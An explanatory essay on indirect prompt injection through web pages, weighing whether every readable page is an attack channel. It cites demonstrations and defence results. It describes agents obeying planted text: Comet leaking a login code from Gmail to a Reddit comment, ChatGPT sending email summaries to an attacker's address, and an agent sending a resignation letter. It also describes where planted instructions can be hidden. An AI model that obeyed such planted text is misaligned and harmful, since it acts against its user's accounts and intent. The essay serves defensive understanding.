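# Is every web page an AI assistant can open a channel for prompt injection?

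## What the claim says and how a web page reaches an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read web pages for their users. A person pastes in a link and asks for a summary, or asks a question and lets the assistant search, or hands it a browser and a job to do. In each case text that a stranger wrote ends up in the same input as the person's request. Prompt injection is an attack on that arrangement: someone writes text that a language model will take for an instruction, and so gets the model to do something its user or developer did not want. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has put the general claim about the web in its plainest form: "every webpage an agent visits is a potential vector for attack". (An agent here is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions.)

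The risk of prompt injection from a web page depends on how the page is fetched and processed before it reaches the model, and on what the model can do after reading it.

### From the link to the answer

When a user asks an assistant to "summarise this page" and gives a link, the language model cannot open the link by itself. It produces text, and the software around it fetches the page. *Web fetch tool*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the sequence. The developer tells the model that a fetch tool exists. When a request points to a particular page, the model writes a call to the tool with the address in it. Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text of the page, or extract the text if the address leads to a PDF, and return it in a tool result with the page's title, address and time of retrieval. The model then writes its summary with that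 result as part of its input.

That input is the model's context, meaning all the text and images it receives for one response, whoever wrote them. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the page. The page is often by far the largest part. Google's *URL context*, the documentation for a similar tool for Gemini models, shows a sample request with 27 tokens of prompt and 10,309 tokens added by the tool (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software labels the page as a tool result, but the label and the page are both just text in the context. The argument that every readable page is an injection channel starts from this fact.

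Many restrictions can keep all or part of a page from reaching the model on this route. Anthropic's tool handles only text and PDFs, and it does not support pages that build their content with JavaScript. It rejects addresses longer than 250 characters and any address that has not already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or earlier search results. Developers can limit it to a list of domains or block others. The tool cuts off very long pages at a limit the developer sets, and the newer version lets Claude write and run code that filters the page before any of it enters the context. The tool also keeps cached copies, so the model may read an older version of a page. Google's tool looks for a stored copy first and fetches the live page only if it has none. It cannot get past logins or paywalls.

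A search index is a different route, because the user doesn't have to name a page. AWS's *Web Search* documents such a tool for OpenAI models that run on Amazon's cloud. The model writes search queries and receives titles, addresses and short extracts from an index that Amazon maintains. It can also request the content of a specific page, which comes from Amazon's cache. At present, neither operation touches the live web. An attacker who relies on this route has to get a page into the index, the page has to come up for a question that somebody asks, and the extract has to include the attacker's instruction.

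OpenAI's search tool for developers has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page, plus settings for how much web text reaches the model. OpenAI notes that the model often consults more addresses than its answer cites. A page can therefore have been in the model's context without the reader of the answer knowing.

An agentic browser is one in which a model reads pages and also clicks, types and navigates for the user. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop: the model observes a page, reasons about how far the task has got, issues an action such as a click, and observes the result. Depending on the product, the model may observe the Document Object Model (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page), a screenshot, or both. OpenAI tells site owners that its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, interprets a page's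 structure through ARIA tags, the labels that web developers write for screen readers. Anthropic warns users of its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab to understand its content. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, web content in that product reaches the model through tool results, much as it does with the fetch tool, and the company runs trained detectors over those results to look for likely attacks. Because the loop repeats, a browsing task can expose the model to many pages, possibly none of them chosen by the user, while summarizing a single link exposes it only to the page the user chose.

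The page representation, which is the form in which a model receives a page, also determines which parts of the page reach the model. The same page can therefore deliver an instruction to one assistant and not to another. A comment in the HTML source, which is invisible on screen, can reach a model that receives the raw HTML but not one that receives only a screenshot. Words drawn into an image appear in a screenshot but not in the page's plain text.

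### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people first used it for what researchers now call direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal them. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in outside content that an assistant reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The user may only have asked for a summary. A planted instruction is text that an attacker or site owner puts on a page for a model to obey.

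Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They built mock applications around OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading the open page, fetching URLs and handling email. They also attacked a real product, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could open in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open. The team wrote instructions into HTML comments on local pages, so that no stranger would come across them, and opened those pages with the sidebar on.

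The attack worked in Greshake and colleagues' sessions with Bing Chat, which tried to get a user to reveal his real name, promoted a phishing offer and gave wrong summaries of search results. They also noticed that Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page, and that in most cases the effect of an injection lasted for the rest of the conversation. The team described these demonstrations as qualitative, and they do not measure how often such an attack would succeed. Injection was also possible against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, but it became much less effective once the researchers embedded it in a larger application.

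That spring the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's plugins, add-ons that let the assistant read web pages and use other services. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace the Red, he describes having ChatGPT visit a page whose text caused it to start a flight search through a different plugin, without further input from the user. A second page directed ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, a plugin with access to mail and other accounts, summarise it, and append the summary to a web address that the attacker controlled. When ChatGPT opened that address, it sent the attacker the summary. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working proof of concept he had seen of an injection that extracted private data through ChatGPT's plugins. Zapier responded by adding a confirmation step.

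In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu recall that an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article, and that models not trained for such attacks would often follow the instructions in the text. They report that newer models are less vulnerable to this, and that attackers have moved towards methods more like a con artist's.

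### Four conditions

A harmless test shows how many conditions an attack depends on. For the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a reporter repeated Rehberger's flight trick. The reporter copied one of the site's own articles, added a line at the end telling the bot to look for flights from Seattle to Hawaii, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the copy. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then began to plan the trip and started a flight search without asking. Four conditions had to hold for the trick to work.

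1. The assistant opens the page. ChatGPT did so because the reporter supplied the link. Without a link from somewhere, or a place in search results, the page could have waited for a very long time. A blocked domain or an access error would also have ended things here.
2. The planted text enters the context. The line stood at the end of the article, so a tool that cuts off long pages might have lost it. A filter that kept only the passages about the article's subject might have removed it too, and a cached copy from before the edit would not have contained it.
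3. The model obeys the text. ChatGPT could have written its summary and ignored the line, or mentioned to the reporter that the page contained an odd request about flights.
4. The resulting act has an effect. ChatGPT had a flight-search plugin to call. Without one it could have announced a trip to Hawaii and got no further. Even with one, the damage was a little wasted time. Buying a ticket would have taken a tool that can spend money, and a confirmation step would have given the reporter a chance to say no.

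One can write this as a product of probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

P(attack works) = P(page opened) × P(text enters context, given that) × P(model obeys, given that) × P(act has an effect, given that)

If any factor is zero, so is the result. If one request in a thousand leads to the page, the attack can succeed on at most one request in a thousand, even against a model that obeys everything it reads. An attacker who can send the victim a link improves those odds greatly. In all of the 2023 web page demonstrations described above, the first factor was fixed at one because the person running the test also opened the page. This is a sensible way to test whether a model will obey, but it does not measure how often the situation would come up.

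OpenAI's account of ChatGPT fits this scheme. Most of the attacks it sees are attempts to make the assistant pass secret information from a conversation to someone else. In most of the cases it knows of, the model refuses, so the attack fails at the third condition. When the model complies, a separate check called Safe Url looks for links that would send information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission, so the attack fails at the fourth condition. OpenAI gives no counts, and it can describe only the attacks it noticed.

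### Three readings of "general"

People who call injection through web pages a general problem can mean quite different things by it.

The claim may mean that any page could carry planted instructions. That depends on the web and who can write on it, and checking it requires no experiment on a model. Rehberger observes that the injection need not come from the page's owner, because anyone who controls some of the text on the page can plant it. Anthropic also lists embedded documents, advertisements and dynamically loaded scripts as places where an instruction might sit.

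Or they may mean that any assistant is affected. That is a claim about models and the products around them, so supporting it requires trying attacks on many assistants with different tools, filters and training.

Or they may mean that the attack works dependably, which is a claim about rates. Shadwell and Spânu reproduce one attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It came by email rather than on a web page, and it worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. That rate is alarming for anything that touches an inbox, but it was measured for one message, one wording of the user's request and one product at one time.

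Arguments about the claim fairly often go wrong by treating evidence for one of these readings as evidence for the others. Rehberger's email demonstration proved that a web page could make one assistant leak private data through one pair of plugins in 2023, but not that other assistants would do the same, or that ChatGPT would do it nine times out of ten. A survey that found planted instructions on a million pages would establish that people write them, but not whether models follow them. And if a well-defended model resists every attack in a test, pages can still carry the instructions, and a product with weaker defenses may still act on them.

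There are roughly three views of the claim. The first is that every page an assistant can read is an injection channel, because a model takes in instructions and data together, so anyone who writes the data can put instructions in front of the model. The second is that the channel is real but weak against well-trained models. People who hold this view can point to results such as Anthropic's report, covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that no attack on its Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. The third is that the danger lies in what the assistant can do. On this view, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the assistant, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence, and a web page supplies only the source.

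## The case that every page an assistant can read is an injection channel

The view that every readable page is an injection channel rests on how language models take in text, so it does not depend on the success of any particular attack. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in that sequence enforces who wrote what, since the labels that the software adds are only more text.
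3. Someone other than the user writes the page, and on almost any site strangers can add text of their own.

If all three are true, any page that an assistant reads is a possible channel for someone else's instructions.

Security researchers now commonly state the first two premises. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to applications that combine developers' instructions with third-party data in one context and cannot reliably separate them. The browser maker Brave gives the broadest statement in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (June 2026). It argues that any system that mixes trusted instructions and untrusted content in a shared context carries the risk, whether its model runs in a data centre or on the user's computer. On this view, the system's design can change the form of the risk but cannot remove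 it.

The missing boundary matters because the people who write pages have no right to direct the assistant. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a page's author may decide what the page contains, but that gives them no authority over the user's task.

People mean three things by "general", and the argument fully establishes only the first, that any page could carry planted instructions. On the second, it shows that every assistant built this way is exposed, but not that every assistant will obey. Testing that takes experiments, such as a competition in which attackers broke all 13 models they faced. The third is how often attacks work, which the argument doesn't address, because a model that ignored planted instructions 99.99% of the time would still satisfy every premise.

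### Why labels do not settle who is speaking

Assistants label their input, which can make the second premise look wrong at first. Chat models divide the context into roles such as system, user and tool, and developers train them to treat user text as orders and tool text as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use these labels to identify where text came from in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

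Researchers wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the tags for five different roles. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the surrounding tags from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Next, they relabelled messages from real users as tool output. If the labels had determined how the models processed the messages, the classifier should have identified them as tool text. Across four models, it instead gave a 76–88% probability that they were user text and never more than 20% that they were tool text, which suggests that the models relied mostly on how the text sounded.

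This affected behaviour too. The team tried 1,000 times to make an agent send a private file to an outside server while it was summarising a web page. They kept the command the same and varied the wording around it. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the team leaves larger ones to future work.

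One of Brave's tests suggests that confusion about the source of instructions may not fully explain why injections work. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents, to summarise a page containing hidden instructions. The agent opened a form on a site that Brave controlled, entered the conversation history and submitted it. Its written reasoning noted that the instructions were embedded in the page, but it followed them anyway. Such reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model acts, but here the agent seems to have identified the source correctly and still treated the text as authoritative.

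### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language many programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by inserting the visitor's input directly into an SQL command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change what the command did, and perhaps read or delete the whole database.

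Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the visitor's text as a value to look up, even if the text is valid SQL.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no underlying distinction between instructions and data. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruitment system that sends a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model receives the instruction and the CV as a single text and predicts what comes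 next. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the text, or mark the data to make it stand out, but the underlying system still does not separate instructions from data.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. OpenAI has likewise said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

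This evidence describes current models and does not prove that nobody could build one with a proper boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured how well nine models separate the two and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for it. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning did not produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of all tokens that belong to data, so the same word has a different internal form in a web page than in a request. This improved the models' separation scores and makes the distinction easier to learn, but the model still has to act on it. A June 2026 review, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, still lists stronger separation as an open research problem and warns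 that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

The nearest thing to a parameterised query involves the markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins. A program called a tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens before a model reads it, and chat models reserve some of these tokens for the markers. If a web page contains the characters that spell a marker, a common server setup converts them into the reserved token, and part of the page can look to the model like a new message from someone with more authority. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which forged markers raised attack success on a set of agent tasks from 5.18% to 32.05%.

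The operator of the server can prevent the conversion by encoding the same characters as ordinary text. This is a real separation, because the attacker chooses the characters but not how the server encodes them. When Zhan and colleagues tested this defence on four families of open models, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of them. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it fell by only 8, because the model could recognise the forged turn from its text alone. On Llama-3.1, an attacker could restore the attack with ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie close to those of the reserved ones. The team also found that in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the standard setting for this defence does not cover the markers that surround tool output, which is where web pages arrive.

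Even without these gaps, the defence would only stop a page from forging markers. A page can also address the assistant in plain English, which has no markers to neutralise. SQL text is harmless if the database doesn't parse it as SQL, but a language model has to interpret the English on a page to summarise it.

### Comet, condition by condition

The best-known demonstration against an agentic browser concerns Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published it in August 2025. Both work for Brave, which was building a browsing assistant of its own and so had a commercial interest in the comparison, though it also gave Perplexity nearly four weeks' notice. All four conditions for an attack held:

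1. The assistant opened the page. The user was already looking at a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the current page. The attacker needed no website and no link, only a comment on a post that somebody would read.
2. The planted text entered the context. The instructions sat in a comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page directly to its model, including the hidden comment.
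3. The model obeyed. Chaikin and Sahib attribute this to Comet's failure to distinguish the user's request from the page. They show the attack working, but give no number of attempts or success rate.
4. The resulting acts had an effect. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address and used it to request a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. With these the attacker could take over the Perplexity account.

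The user did nothing after the first click. The attack also got around the same-origin policy, one of the web's oldest protections, which stops code on one site from reading the user's data on another. The assistant read the data from Gmail with the user's own access and carried the result back to Reddit, so Reddit's page never had to read anything from Gmail itself.

Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix within two days. Brave retested the next day, July 28, and found the fix incomplete. On August 13 another test indicated that the vulnerability was fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. It later added that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again. But Perplexity's head of communications told the press "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser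 faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. On October 1 Brave found another injection route, through screenshots.

Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the firm describes how four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

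If the shared-context argument is right, repeated repairs are to be expected, since each patch blocks particular attacks but leaves instructions and data mixed. But poor engineering would explain much of the Comet case too. Chaikin and Sahib first recommend separating the user's request from the page when sending both to the model, and by their account Comet had not done even that. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed the Tabstack attack within three weeks of Brave's report, and Brave confirmed that the fix worked. The Comet case is good evidence that a comment on a respectable site can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that every browser would have failed in the same way.

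### Where a planted instruction can sit

The Comet instruction was hidden, but visible text can also carry an injection. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), also tested Fellou, another agentic browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. It sent the page to its model as soon as the user told it to go there, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary.

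An attacker can hide instructions in many parts of a web page. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool that can put an instruction in an HTML comment, make it invisible with the page's styling code, or work it into a normal-looking paragraph, at any of six points including the page header, the footer and the scripts. *LoginTrap* (2026) adds pop-ups, banners, advertisements and the accessibility tree, the version of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers. An assistant that works from screenshots will miss an HTML comment, but it may detect text that a person cannot see. For the October attack on Comet, Brave wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, text recognition apparently recovered the words and passed them to the model with the question. A filter on the page's text would have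 missed them.

Much of the text on web pages comes from people with no connection to the site. On a shopping site, an attacker can write product reviews or, as a seller, product descriptions. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) limits its simulated attackers to such content. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT through the comments under a blog post. ChatGPT passed the page to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's saved memories, so an injection there should have been harmless. But SearchGPT's answer became part of the conversation. Tenable's comment made SearchGPT end its answer with further instructions, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent the next message. OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the problems, but several of the demonstrations still worked on GPT-5 when Tenable published.

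Tenable also reached ChatGPT users who had not named any page. Its researchers set up websites on very narrow topics and served the planted instruction only to OpenAI's software, so ordinary visitors would see an innocent page. Once the sites were in the search index, a question about the topic was enough to trigger the attack. Because the topics were so narrow, the sites had almost no competition in the search results and were easy for ChatGPT to find. An attacker targeting people who ask about mortgages would have a much harder time.

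Prompt injections can also reach an assistant through content other than web pages. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, PDFs, database records, images and audio as carriers. Brave's tests included Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as a person types and runs its model entirely on the computer. Text in a local document changed the suggestions and could make the user's credentials appear in them. The user still had to press a key to accept a suggestion, which limited the harm.

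### Instructions in the link itself

A link can also carry an instruction. Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, so a click opens the assistant with the prompt already in its input box. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts requested the summary the user expected, then instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. In links found in email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Free tools make the buttons easy to add to a site.

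These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

A prefilled prompt is a borderline case of indirect injection, because a third party writes it but it arrives where the user's own words normally go. A defence that separates the user's request from web content would therefore treat it as trusted. Making the user look at the text before it goes to the model helps. ChatGPT used to submit such prompts automatically, so one click was enough to send one to the model. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI added protection against automatic submission after Tenable reported the problem in April 2025.

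### Why a list of approved domains does not close the channel

A company can restrict its assistant to an approved list of sites, which stops an attacker from setting up a page and luring the assistant to it. But the list doesn't control who can write text on the approved sites. Reddit could easily be on such a list, and the Comet instruction was a Reddit comment. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who can write to a wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved domain can still use it for an attack.

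They built their tool for this situation. It sits between the assistant and the web and plants instructions in real pages from approved domains as they arrive, so a company can test its assistant without allowing more domains. They report no success rates, so their work supports the claim that the route exists but doesn't show how often attacks through it succeed.

Redirects also weaken lists. Tenable found that links to bing.com always passed ChatGPT's check for links that could leak private data. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the listed site, so any site in Bing's index had an address that would pass the check.

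A very strict list of allowed pages can give more protection. If an assistant may read only a company's own manuals, and only employees can edit them, an outsider has to break into an account or corrupt a document before planting anything. But the assistant can then no longer search for hotels, compare products or do most of the other things people want web access for.

### People read untrusted text too

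One may object that if a shared stream of input made hijacking inevitable, people couldn't safely read Reddit either. They read their employer's requests and strangers' comments with the same eyes, yet they seldom obey a sentence just because they found it on a web page.

The objection is right that a model doesn't obey text on a page just because it arrives in the same stream as the user's instructions. Models, like careful readers, can often treat an instruction as a fact about the page and carry on with the task. When Ye and colleagues planted ordinary fake user commands in a web page, the attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models they tested, and 26% of the time on that one.

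Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly resist by recognising attacks that resemble those in their training, without a firm grasp of where the text came from. A person treats a transfer request from a manager differently from the same request from a stranger, and usually has some evidence of who is asking beyond the style of the message. Few people would mistake a stranger's comment for their own thoughts, but when the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

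Email fraud is a large business, even though deceiving one accountant teaches a fraudster only a little about how to deceive the next. But millions of people may use the same AI model, so an instruction that works on one person's assistant is worth trying on everyone else's.

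## The case that the channel is real but weak against well-trained models

A model can read a planted instruction without following it. Models learn to follow instructions during training, so developers can also train them to ignore some. People who think the channel is weak can accept that any page may carry an injection and that the labels in the context enforce nothing, because their argument is about the third condition, whether the model obeys. Any stranger can phone a bank and ask a clerk to empty someone's account, but clerks nearly always refuse, so we don't consider the telephone a general method of robbing banks. If models refuse as reliably, web pages are a general channel for injection only in the sense that any page could carry an attempt. Models seldom obey the instructions people have planted on real pages, which fits this view.

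Few people state this view without reservations, but Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, comes close. In remarks quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he says that a well-aligned model, injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode together bring the success rate of injections down to "~0". His claim is about these defences combined in a coding product, and it doesn't cover a model reading the web on its own.

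The companies that publish low attack success rates, including OpenAI, also call the problem unsolved. Adam Gavish of Google's GenAI security team likewise writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A low rate is consistent with an unsolved problem because it covers only the attacks tried so far.

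### Training a model to ignore the page

Developers train models to give their own instructions the highest priority, then the user's, then text from tools. They give the model conversations in which these conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model it released in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time in OpenAI's tests of whether a user can override the developer.

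Ranking helps only if the model can tell which source a sentence came from, and the experiments on role confusion showed that it often judges by style. Developers therefore also train models on pages and messages that contain injections. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this "model hardening". The company used an automated system to write effective injections, meant to extract sensitive information, into realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request.

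SecurityWeek reports how much training helped against one attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which the attacker generates candidate texts, tries them on the target, discards the failures and develops the promising ones until something works. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, both now old models. Training removed almost half the successes, which supports the claim that obedience is adjustable, but an attack that still works about half the time is not weak.

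A developer could also lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse more requests or do less for its users. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes guarding against this by rewarding the defending models during training for finishing the original task as well as for resisting the attack. The company reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Automated attackers

Training against known attacks leaves the unknown ones, so developers have built models to look for them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that OpenAI aimed at the agent in its Atlas browser. The search works as follows:

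1. The attacking model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise its text and tries again, several times over, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and so makes similar ones more likely in future.
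5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist. The records also help the company improve its monitoring and the safety instructions that it puts in the model's context.

OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to them. The attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and it could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

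OpenAI sent the retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company says the new agent detected the injection from the example and warned the user, but its post gives no success rate from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The post is good evidence that OpenAI can find and fix failures, but we can infer little from it about how many remain.

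GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, trains the attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as success. As the defenders improve, the attacker earns rewards only by finding new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

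OpenAI rebuilt an earlier prompt injection competition to test whether GPT-Red could attack scenarios it had not trained on. Human testers attacking GPT-5.1 succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. The human results alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe.

An early version of GPT-Red also found a new kind of direct injection, in which the text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but now succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Ye and colleagues had found much the same weakness when they planted imitation reasoning in web pages. OpenAI's result suggests that training can weaken even attacks that exploit a model's confusion about who is speaking, although a success rate just under 10% would still let many attacks through.

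### Filters and layers around the model

A company can also put a second model, called a classifier, between the web and the assistant to estimate how likely retrieved text is to contain an injection. The software can then remove the text, stop the task or warn the user. Because the company can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, the company can respond more quickly to a new attack.

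Classifiers are best at spotting text that looks like an attack. OpenAI says they usually miss well-developed injections, which can read like ordinary business correspondence. To detect one, a classifier has to identify a lie, often without information about what the user asked for or whether the user has any dealings with the sender.

In 2025, Google listed five defences that supplement Gemini's training: classifiers, security reminders to the model, the removal of suspicious links and formatting, user confirmation, and notices to users about an attack. According to Gavish, Google keeps such defences current in Workspace, its office applications, by collecting reports of new attacks from human testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack, and a system called Simula generates variants of it.

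Google can first change fixed rules to block a particular pattern of text, clean up links or forbid a certain sequence of tool calls, which means editing a configuration rather than retraining a model. It then retrains the classifiers on some of the generated attacks and checks them on others, rewrites the instructions for defences that use a language model, and trains Gemini itself on the new material. Finally, it simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with each defence on and off. Gavish says model hardening has reduced the success of attacks, but gives no rate. The approach makes sense if each layer stops some attacks that the others miss, although an attacker who knows about all the layers may be able to write one text that gets past them all.

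### The rates that developers report

Anthropic's browser tests from late 2025 show how much a rate can depend on the safeguards around a model. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined many techniques known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. The company tested each model alone, with the safeguards from the first preview of its browser extension, and with improved ones. The percentages in Anthropic's results are shares of the attacks that each model encountered:

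| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The early safeguards did little, while the improved ones stopped most of the attacks that had got past the model. Even so, an attacker with 100 attempts in one environment needs only one to succeed, and the chance of that is higher than 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

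The best browser result is still the zero that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released that model in July 2026 and has since released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 says that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injection. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 had failed on about 31% of attempts in a browser test with 129 environments before the safeguards engaged. The tests differed, so this figure doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.5. But it is a reason to check whether any reported zero comes from the model alone or from the whole product with its safeguards.

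The number of tries can matter as much as the safeguards. If an attacker has probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Under the formula, success would have been nearly certain long before then, so the attempts can't have been independent. Some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. A model's resistance to injection in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence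 of its resistance in another.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results from the security firm Gray Swan that follow the same pattern. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% each would give about a 3% chance of at least one success, so here too the successes seem to cluster in particular scenarios.

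These low rates are the strongest evidence for this view, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many assistants encounter an injection. An injection that worked 0.2% of the time would succeed about 2,000 times if a million assistants read it. Whether that counts as weak depends on what each success lets the attacker do.

OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The internal test used attacks from GPT-Red and counted each query separately. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about one failure in 480 queries. OpenAI does not say whether safeguards outside the model were running. It has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be useful.

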